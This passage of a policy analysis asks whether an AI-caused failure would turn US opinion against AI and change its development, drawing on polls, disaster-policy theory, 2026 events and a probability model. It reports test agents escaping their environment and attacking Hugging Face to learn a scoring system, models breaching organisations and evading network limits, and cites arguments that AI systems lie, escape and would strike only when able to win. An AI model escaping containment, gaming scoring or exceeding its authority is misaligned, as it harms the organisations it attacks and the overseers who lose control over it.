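The timing fits, since Quinnipiac's 11-point rise and Gallup's 8-point rise had both happened by May 2026, before the summer's disclosures. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose by 13 points, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11, the largest increase of any age group. Because fear of losing work and dislike of AI grew fastest among the same people, it is reasonable to suspect that one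 causes the other.

People aged 50 to 64 don't fit this pattern. In Pew's surveys, the share of them who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%. Expecting job losses therefore doesn't always make people more hostile to AI. Perhaps people near retirement expect the losses to fall on somebody else.

In a survey reported by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs as their biggest worry about AI, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose lost jobs. Most of those who chose blackouts were presumably thinking of data centres using too much power, not of an AI system shutting down the grid. They might still blame AI for the next long blackout, even if a storm caused it. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the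 University of Chicago, reports a poll in which about two in five Americans expected AI to hurt society more than help it. The institute links data centres to higher bills and worries about reliable supply in the rural areas around them.

These harms can also become political issues. Data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterm elections of November 2026, according to Fortune. A data centre has an address, a planning hearing and neighbours, so people know what to oppose and where, which was not true of the November outages. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters leaned towards economic disruption when asked whether that or loss of human control worried them more.

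Asking people to rank their worries doesn't reveal what would change their minds, however. Americans have had years of news about layoffs and electricity bills but have never lived through a large AI-caused failure, so they are comparing something they know with something they have to imagine. A poll of Ukrainians in March 1986, the month before the Chernobyl disaster, would hardly have ranked reactor explosions first. The ranking also seems less lopsided than it was. In October, 73% in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. AP-NORC found people about equally keen for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers.

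Future data could help separate the two explanations. Tech Trenches cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give for layoffs. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts from January to October 2026, but for only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly total of the year. If AI-related layoffs stay rare through 2027 and opinion keeps getting worse, jobs become a weaker explanation for the shift.

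Both explanations can also apply at once. The Spanish-language HeadTopics article *Desconfianza Masiva en Tech* reports that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2025 and 41% in 2026. It argues that the outages will probably make those companies a favourite target in the 2028 presidential election. That seems plausible, though the distrust predates the outages.

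### Whether people get used to incidents

The opposite worry is that repeated incidents will make people care less. The first time card payments fail for an afternoon, the outage leads the news and people wonder what else might break. By the fifth time, editors give the story less space, and people carry some cash and know from the earlier outages that service will probably return by evening. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated event habituation. If it happens with AI, a run of small failures would leave the public less alarmed by a later, large one.

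The evidence for this is thin. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the share of voters who say AI makes them worried has fallen over three years, though it remains around four in ten. Pew's finding that concern has been flat since 2023 would also fit, as would the drop in concern among people aged 50 to 64. But people might be less worried because they find AI useful, or because they never heard about the incidents. Concern would also stay flat if everyone inclined to worry was already worried by 2023.

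Other results count against habituation. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, yet opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026. So greater familiarity hasn't reliably made people more relaxed. Annenberg did find that 34% of heavy AI users were negative about it, compared with 46% of people who never used it. But that may only mean that people who dislike AI avoid it, and even the heavy users were more often negative than positive. Reactions to the November outages didn't suggest habituation either. Two thirds of Americans told YouGov that major outages had become more frequent than usual, and people don't generally remark on how often something happens if they are used to it.

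Repeated incidents could also make people more concerned. One outage is easy to dismiss as bad luck, but a tenth might convince people that something is wrong with the whole system. Pollsters could test this by asking the same question just before and just after several incidents of similar size. The jump in concern should shrink each time if people are getting used to incidents, but if their grievance is building, it should grow or concern should fall less between incidents. The polls on the July attack, the September disclosures and the November outages used different questions, so they can't show which is happening.

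Even if people became very used to small AI failures, that might not protect AI companies from the reaction to a disaster. People who have frequent short power cuts buy candles and stop complaining, but that doesn't prepare them for a week without heating. Small failures would protect the companies more if they led people to explain a large one as ordinary computer trouble.

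## From public anger to a change in AI development

An AI-caused failure could turn most of the public against AI without changing what AI companies do, because voters don't write safety rules or decide which models to train. The fifth link depends on people who can act on public anger, such as legislators, regulators, investors and the companies' own executives. Political scientists have studied how disasters lead to new laws, and events in 2026 provide two smaller tests involving AI.

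### How a shock becomes a law

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared US oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents as focusing events. He found that a disaster mostly helps people who were already campaigning for change. It gives them vivid evidence that the current policy has failed, and journalists and politicians who used to ignore them start to listen. Defenders of the policy reply that the event was a rare exception or that existing rules are good enough. Where no organised group is ready to explain what a disaster means, as with many hurricanes, Congress tends to pay for relief and leave policy unchanged.

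The Exxon Valdez oil spill is one of his main examples. Congress had been arguing since the mid-1970s about who should pay for oil spills. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and 17 months later Congress passed a law that raised shipowners' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls. Much of that law came from bills that had failed before the spill.

John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why the same event can produce a law in one year and nothing in another. Policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that officials can't ignore, a workable proposal, and favourable politics. Together they open a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, somebody also has to push a proposal through while the window is open. Kingdon called such people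 policy entrepreneurs.

Suppose an AI agent stops card payments across the United States for two days. If a bill requiring outside tests of such agents has already had its hearings, its sponsors can attach it to the next spending bill. If nobody has written one, Congress will spend months drafting it, and by then public attention will have moved elsewhere. The president could veto the bill in either case.

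Kingdon also thought a crisis seldom changes policy by itself and usually works by reinforcing a worry people already have. Most Americans were already wary of AI, which makes the fourth link harder to satisfy but may make the fifth easier.

A policy window can open without a disaster. The Option Space argues that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 opened one, after which the European Union amended its draft AI Act and several governments set up AI safety institutes. None of this led to a binding international agreement.

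### Five possible outcomes

A government can respond to an AI-caused failure in very different ways, and some of them would not satisfy the fifth link.

| Outcome | What it might look like after a payments failure | Would it satisfy the fifth link? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Hearings, apologies and a promise to test software better | No |
| Rules for the affected sector only | Banks must keep a manual fallback for every AI system | Rarely |
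| Liability and audit rules | AI companies pay for damage by their agents, and outside experts test new models | Yes, if companies train or release models differently |
| Limits on frontier AI development | A pause, a ban or a licence for training the most capable models | Yes |
| Faster development for defence | Public money for AI that finds and fixes flaws before attackers do | No, because the claim predicts the opposite |

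Liability changes a company's behaviour by making it pay for harm to others. If a developer thinks its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, its expected liability is $200 million a year, and it has a financial reason to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a company that would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion has little financial reason to care about the other $15 billion, unless the law also makes it buy insurance. Audits may also fail to change how a company trains its models if the auditor can only publish a report and cannot block a release.

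Governments can combine these outcomes. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for example, Congress could require audits of AI companies and pay the same companies to defend the power grid.

### Safety advocates disagree about warning shots

People who fear catastrophe from AI disagree about whether a warning shot would help. Some see it as an opportunity, since it could produce the laws they want, but others think it would achieve little or even do harm.

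People who want to prepare for such a crisis follow Kingdon's logic, whether or not they cite him. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an April opinion piece in The Progressive, calls for legislation "on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as a crisis made it possible. It also calls for giving the government legal authority in advance to shut down a dangerous AI system when a crisis begins. Holly Elmore applies a version of the same idea to voters, arguing that the public must learn beforehand what a warning shot would mean.

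In 2022, Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of AI more capable than people, doubted that a warning shot would help much. By that he meant an event widely blamed on AI and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the 11 September 2001 attacks, so a bank outage would hardly qualify. He guessed that such an event in 2023 would have an 85% chance of making no major difference, 12% of making things a lot worse and 3% of making them a lot better, but he called these numbers very unreliable.

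Bensinger's main reason was that a good response requires people to understand many things about the danger, and a disaster only frightens them. Frightened politicians might pass rules that slowed the most careful companies but not reckless ones. Researchers who resented the rules might turn against safety work. Or governments might conclude that AI is extremely powerful and invest more in it, which is the fifth outcome in the table.

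Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute and want to halt frontier AI development, think society is unprepared to use a warning shot. In August 2025 they wrote in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that AI systems had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in tests, and that the response had been roughly "a collective shrug". They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which could work out why the Apollo 1 spacecraft caught fire in 1967 and redesign it. AI companies often can't explain why a model misbehaved, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

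They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. An AI system that people can switch off after it causes a disaster is probably much weaker than the superintelligence they fear. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, they suggest, AI companies might say that the real danger was misuse and that the companies needed to build better defensive AI quickly. They cite the failure to ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19 as a precedent.

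Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one exception to their argument. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq because some officials already wanted to, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in a similar way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban. This view is close to Birkland's finding, and it means the new law doesn't have to be logically connected to the disaster.

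A convincing event could also come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not attack until it could win, so the first unmistakable sign of danger might be an attack that people could not stop. Bensinger thought a warning shot was more likely to come in the last six years before the decisive moment than earlier, and possibly only weeks before it. Others who work on AI safety reply that today's systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so clumsy, partial failures are more likely to come first.

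The events of July 2026 support that reply and are some evidence against the prediction that there would be little reaction. But they don't settle Bensinger's main doubt, which is whether lawmakers would choose useful rules.

### Why sceptics expect AI development to continue

People who expect no halt to AI development probably most often cite the economy's dependence on it. PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident" Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), an opinion piece, says that companies have invested more than a trillion dollars in AI infrastructure and that stopping development would endanger a fragile economy. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) reports that the AI executives planning for a disaster expect politicians to face the same problem. The best counterargument comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when the government rescued the banks because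 the economy depended on them, but Congress then imposed stricter rules on them in 2010. Dependence on AI makes a long halt unlikely, but it doesn't rule out audits, which would cost far less.

President Trump cites rivalry with China as the reason not to restrict AI development. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September, as quoted in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Yet his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Axios, 2026). Mythos later returned in limited form with added safeguards. So the rivalry doesn't prevent temporary restrictions on a leading American model, though it remains a strong argument against a pause that China doesn't join.

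Freely downloadable models are harder to control. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, and a law that stops OpenAI from releasing its next model would not affect a Chinese model already on a criminal's computer. Curi reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only defensive AI can solve this problem, which is an argument for faster development. Governments could still limit the next generation of models, because training them takes expensive data centres that governments can find and regulate, but every country with such data centres would have to cooperate.

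Companies can also lobby against new rules. They have money and expertise, and many members of Congress know little about AI. But businesses tend to have the most influence over issues that the public ignores, and a disaster would temporarily end that advantage. The companies also disagree about regulation, and some would accept rules that their competitors would find harder to meet. Lobbying after a disaster therefore seems more likely to change what a law says than to stop it from passing.

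The last reason, that any remedy would be confined to banks or power companies, seems the strongest. Financial and energy regulators already exist, know the companies and can act without a new law. The mandatory grid standards that followed the 2003 blackout, for example, did not cover the software industry. But sector rules can sometimes extend to suppliers. The European Union already lets financial supervisors oversee banks' most important technology suppliers, and a regulator with such powers could in principle require an AI company to make its models safer. If the same model caused failures at banks, hospitals and water systems, the problem would also be too broad for any one of their regulators to handle.

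Together, these reasons make a lasting halt to frontier AI development unlikely after a failure at one bank or utility. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that liability and audit rules would follow, because companies could keep building under those rules.

### What followed the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "unprecedented", according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

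Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. These incidents are a useful test of the fifth link because nobody seriously disputed that AI was involved, but the test is only partial because none of them was a failure at a bank or utility.

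Members of Congress reacted within days. On 23 July two House members, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models.

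A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the attack to argue for a broader frontier AI bill she had introduced with a Republican colleague. She called the attack "the latest preview" of a catastrophic risk, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

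Some of this work had probably begun before OpenAI's disclosure, because two days is very little time to write a bill from scratch. Congress had a visible problem and several proposals, which met two of Kingdon's three conditions. The third, favorable politics, was missing because Trump opposed mandatory rules and Republicans controlled Congress. By late November, none of these bills had become law.

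The alarm grew again on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science team, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at over 10%. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. Even so, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* said the chance of an AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

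The companies changed more than the law did. The table compares the main changes with their likeliest causes.

| Change | Date in 2026 | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes two models offline | June | Government order, before the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks and delays its largest planned training run | August | The attack, and the hacking ability of its new model |
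| Anthropic stops outside cyber tests and pauses some riskier training for several weeks | August | Its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | September | Agents evading network restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |

Public pressure doesn't seem to have been the main cause of any of these changes. The pauses followed technical discoveries rather than bad polls, and much of the paused work was internal and never seen by customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both present the August measures as safety decisions, though companies prefer to describe their decisions that way. The companies also knew that another break-in could bring lawsuits or a government order.

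Investors may have added to the pressure. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and financial experts suggested that they might have to disclose catastrophic risks to buyers, according to *AI doomsday fears mount as researchers warn of existential risks*. Investors can worry about such risks even if most voters don't, so a safety failure could lead to a change in AI development without any shift in public opinion.

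Public alarm probably had more influence on what executives said. The day after Coxon's departure, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory federal safety rules before adjourning in December. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But OpenAI had already published a proposal for federal rules on 2 June, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, so the alarm can't fully explain its position.

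On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It resembles the audit outcome, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Anger about the July attack can't have caused the state laws in California and New York, because both came before it. California already required AI companies to report catastrophes when The Progressive published its opinion piece in April. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, though the law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

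### Washington after the November outages

The outages of 12 to 17 November affected far more people than the agents' break-ins, though AI's role in them was much less clear. They dominated a long-scheduled House Homeland Security Committee hearing on 18 November. *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, again attributed the outages to separate maintenance upgrades. Clayton accepted that the American people "should ask us these questions", according to *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026).

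Most practical responses concerned the systems that had failed. The FAA paused the installation of certain routers (FOX 5 DC, *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for another $50 billion for the FAA and got a cool reception (Head Topics, *Congress Demands Answers After Trump Dismisses Major US Infrastructure Outages*). Senator Rand Paul suggested that the agency first use $3.4 billion it already had but couldn't spend freely. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before installing large patches, but added, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it" (The Vanguard USA, *DNI Clayton*, 2026).

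A bill introduced that day by the Republican Morgan Luttrell and the Democrat Ritchie Torres went a little further. It would create a national board within the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent more, according to OhmyNews' *미 "IT 장애 일상화 우려" 속 CISA 수장 지명자 '1·6 공격 부인'*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. A review board wouldn't restrict AI companies, but it could strengthen the third link next time, because an official finding that AI caused a failure would be much harder to dismiss than an anonymous briefing.

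Senator Mark Warner acted much as Kingdon would predict. According to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he blamed rushed patches for the outages, then called for an AI bill he had introduced in the summer, arguing that it could have provided advance warning. He also expected the patching to make systems safer eventually, which gives little reason to stop AI.

Representative Ro Khanna put more of the blame on GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Explains 'What’s Really Going On' With Series of Tech Outages* (2026), he argued that its release forced organisations to patch faster. He wanted CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff the year before, to rehire people and coordinate the patching. If he is right, slowing down American companies wouldn't have prevented the outages, which supports the sceptics' point about open models.

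Other politicians doubted that anyone had established the cause. Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence specialists to challenge the official account and report by 1 December, according to myMotherLode's *Schumer*. F-News' *US-Ausfälle* reports that Republican Keith Self wondered whether the government was hiding a cyberattack. By 20 November, other senators were warning the White House about AI-enabled cyber threats, according to Miller's *Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate* (2026).

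None of these proposals would limit frontier AI development. The immediate response to the outages was mostly hearings, repairs and better patching, as the sceptics would predict. That response was reasonable, since AI may have had nothing to do with the largest outages. But it also shows that alarm about infrastructure doesn't automatically become a demand to slow AI, even when people suspect AI is involved.

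### What the new Congress and the companies are planning

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, nine days before the first outage. They plan bills on electricity costs from data centres, independent tests of advanced models and liability for harm, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Senator Bernie Sanders told McQue that he also wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. These plans were not a response to the November outages, and voters' anger about data centres influenced some of them more than fear of a disaster did.

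Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial company Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Democrats could also put AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto. Sanders thinks Trump might drop his opposition, because he "changes his mind every day".

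Congressional committees can question AI executives under oath without the president's approval, and Representative Greg Casar wants them to do so. Hearings could keep a failure in the news for months and reveal what a company knew beforehand. Such revelations can revive fading public anger, as the inquiry after Three Mile Island showed.

Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November after the election result, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's spending would pay off. The fall shows that expected regulation can hurt AI companies before any law exists, but not by how much, since both worries affected prices on the same day.

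AI companies are preparing for the same opportunity as their critics. Curi reports that their planning for a disaster consists mainly of racing to educate members of Congress. Executives knew in October that regulation had no chance of passing then, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. They expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but to struggle because of the economy, open models and divisions in their party.

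In Kingdon's terms, the companies are trying to be policy entrepreneurs too. If a disaster happened in 2027, Congress would have several audit, reporting and kill-switch bills to choose from, some with Republican sponsors and a little industry support. Experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system, but politicians under pressure may prefer passing an imperfect bill to waiting for a better one. A ban on superintelligence would have fewer supporters and stronger opponents. The most likely new federal law after a clear AI-caused disaster would therefore set audit and liability rules, perhaps with emergency powers to suspend a model.

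That judgement assumes a disaster roughly the size of this report's threshold. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington had set aside party differences during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. PJ Media replies that both are irrelevant to today's more bitter politics. The aide is right that very large shocks can produce laws that seemed impossible a month earlier, but a payments failure that lasted a day would put much less pressure on Congress than either crisis did.

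### When a shock leads to an international agreement

National rules can't control models that other countries train, so some advocates hope that a warning shot would lead to a treaty. The Option Space compared several earlier shocks and identified five conditions that made an international agreement more likely.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | An AI agent stops card payments in one country |
|---|---|---|
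| An established body can draft a treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No body with similar expertise and standing |
| The cause is clear | Fallout came from one reactor | Bank, AI company and possible attackers blame each other |
| The harm crosses borders | Radiation reached much of Europe | Mostly not |
| Governments have reasons to cooperate | The Soviet Union faced foreign pressure and was becoming more open | The United States and China compete over AI |
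| A solution is ready | Rules for warning neighbours and sending help | Several national bills, but no agreed treaty |

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, despite the Cold War. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the lawyers and engineers to draft the conventions. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

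Much of the work that leads to regulation can come before a shock, as it did with the treaty on the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that common industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for ten years. When researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985, a United Nations body was already working on the problem and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. AI companies have no comparable substitute for frontier AI, so they have less reason to stop resisting regulation.

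COVID-19 met some of the conditions but led to a weaker result. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States. They also never agreed on how the pandemic began. Disputes about the cause could be just as damaging after an AI disaster, particularly if one government suspected another of an attack.

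The Option Space acknowledges that these cases are few and that the conditions overlap, but a bank failure in one country would meet hardly any of the conditions. A week-long blackout across several countries would meet more of them because its harm would cross borders, but someone would still have to show that AI caused it. Even the quick agreement after Chernobyl did less than many advocates want for AI. Its two conventions required countries to report nuclear accidents and arranged for them to help each other, but didn't limit how many reactors anyone could build.

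## Combining the links into a probability

The evidence on the five links is uneven but enough to put rough numbers on the whole claim. Let *r* be the number of large failures a year from any cause, and *s* the share of them that AI causes. Let *a* be the chance that the public blames AI for an AI-caused failure, *o* the chance that opinion shifts and stays shifted, and *d* the chance that AI development changes as a result. Each chance is conditional on the earlier links holding.

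Failures that satisfy all five links then happen *r* × *s* × *a* × *o* × *d* times a year. If they happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *T* years is:

1 − exp(−*r* · *s* · *a* · *o* · *d* · *T*)

*T* limits only when the failure happens. Congress could pass a law a year later and the failure would still count.

### Two illustrative cases

A sceptic might assume that large failures happen once every two years (*r* = 0.5) and that AI causes a tenth of them (*s* = 0.1). If *a* is 0.5 and both *o* and *d* are 0.3, failures that complete the chain happen 0.00225 times a year, or about once every 440 years. The chance of one within two years is about 0.45%.

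Someone more alarmed might assume two large failures a year, half of them caused by AI, with *a* at 0.8 and both *o* and *d* at 0.5. That gives a rate of 0.2 a year and a two-year chance of about 33%.

All these inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer can vary. The alarmed rate is 89 times the sceptical one. The first two inputs account for a factor of 20 and the other three for a factor of 4.4, so these two people mostly disagree about how often AI will cause large failures.

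The alarmed value of *r*, two a year, is hard to defend. The United States has had at least four failures over the threshold in 24 years, or 0.17 a year. A rate of two would make sense only with a much lower threshold, and smaller failures would be less likely to change anyone's mind.

### A case based on the evidence

The third case covers the United States, because most of the evidence on blame, opinion and law is American. Software contributed significantly to one of the four large US failures. The base-rate estimate was that AI will make such software-related failures 1.5 to 3 times as common. This case uses 2.5 as the middle value, because shared suppliers are a reason to favour the upper half of that range. That would mean 5.5 large failures over 24 years, including 1.5 caused by AI under the wider reading.

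| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, large US failures a year | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| *s*, share caused by AI | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| *a*, public blames AI | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *o*, lasting shift in opinion | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *d*, development changes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Chance over two years** | **0.08%** | **1.1%** | **3.9%** |

The values for *a*, *o* and *d* are judgements, and others are defensible. People should find it easy to blame an AI agent that wipes a bank's records, but after an attack they may blame the attacker, which keeps *a* well below 1.

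For *o*, a shift counts as lasting if opinion a year later is still at least 5 points worse than the earlier trend would have made it. About half of the initial shift remained a year after the most frightening nuclear accidents, but the driverless car accidents had little visible effect on the polls. A payments outage looks more like the car accidents, and a deadly winter blackout more like the nuclear ones.

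The middle value of *d* reflects the audit and liability bills already in Congress, some with sponsors from both parties, and Trump's power to veto them until January 2029. It also has to leave out changes that would have happened anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert, without assuming a disaster, gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

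The middle values give about a 12% chance of a large AI-caused failure in the United States within two years. If one happens, there is an 18% chance (range 6% to 40%) that people blame AI and public opinion shifts lastingly, and a 9% chance (range 2% to 24%) that AI development also changes.

The 9% is an average over very different failures. Suppose that nine in ten failures would barely pass the threshold and have a 3% chance of completing the rest of the chain, while one in ten would be a catastrophe with a 60% chance. The average is about 9%, and the catastrophes account for two thirds of it. The 9% estimate is therefore much too high for a day without card payments and much too low for a week without heating.

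### Which input matters most

A result this small roughly doubles when any input doubles, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. In the table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| *s* | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| *a* | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| *o* | 0.6% | 1.9% |
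| *d* | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The chance of a lasting shift in opinion affects the result most, followed closely by AI's share of failures. But this ranking holds only if the ranges are about right. The insiders who spoke to Axios would reject the range for AI-caused failures, since their forecast implies at least 0.69 a year, or 11 times the middle value here. Using 0.69 and keeping *a*, *o* and *d* unchanged raises the two-year result to about 12%. Even if the insiders are right about how often AI will cause disasters, the full claim would probably still be false, unless those disasters are much worse than the threshold requires.

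### What November 2026 should change

The November outages barely affect *r*, because none of them met the threshold. They are more relevant to *s*, although only as small examples of what might cause a large failure.

In the middle case, AI causes 60% of large software failures. One way to update that figure is to treat it as three AI-caused failures out of five earlier ones, then add the November outages whose operators gave a usable explanation. Microsoft ruled out AI agents, and the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Those count as two failures without an AI cause. JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency may have been hurriedly patching flaws that AI found, so each counts as half a failure caused by AI.

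That makes four AI-caused failures out of nine, or 44%, which lowers *s* from 0.27 to 0.17. If investigators confirm that AI-found flaws caused both of the doubtful outages, *s* would be 0.24, and if they rule it out, *s* would be 0.11. But outages this small, none of which began with an attack, should count for less than they do in this calculation, so about 0.2 is a fair compromise.

The November failures should lower *a* slightly. Politicians and journalists suggested within days that AI might be responsible, but 46% of the likely voters in the Rasmussen poll believed there had been a coordinated cyberattack. Trump blamed the flight failure on old equipment and the previous administration, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. Suppose half of AI-caused failures are attacks, a quarter follow hurried patches and a quarter are errors by AI systems. If the public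 blames AI for 50% of the attacks, 30% of the patching failures and 90% of the errors, *a* is 0.55.

No pollster has repeated an earlier question about AI since the outages, so there is no good reason to change *o*. With *s* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.55, the two-year result falls from 1.1% to 0.8%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats failures as independent, but they cluster. Hindustan Times' *Azure outage* describes large failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services about a week apart in October 2025. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* counts four in November 2026. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* adds a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October, which disrupted Revolut and Lloyds, but suggests that the failures may not have come "at once".

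If AI-caused failures always came in groups of three, with the same average number per year, the chance of seeing any within two years would be about 4% instead of 12%. But the public would find three failures in a week much harder to dismiss than one. If a group were three times as likely as a single failure to turn the public against AI development, the overall probability would hardly change.

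Small incidents can also add up, but the formula leaves them out because they don't count towards *r*. If six incidents a year each lowered opinion of AI by one point, and each shift shrank by half every year, the combined shift would level off at about 9 points, even though a poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect the effect of any one incident. The total would be smaller if people got used to such incidents.

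The formula also leaves out failures that people wrongly blame on AI. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes how people connected November's real outages to rumours of a planned cyberattack, and they could connect a blackout to AI just as easily. If the public blamed AI for one in ten of the large failures that AI didn't cause, the number of failures blamed on AI would rise by nearly half. A smaller share of these wrongly blamed failures would lead to a lasting shift in opinion, because some people would change their minds when investigators found the real cause.

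A failure could even speed up AI development. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* presented the November outages as an opening for the technology. The formula can't represent this effect because *d* can't be negative.

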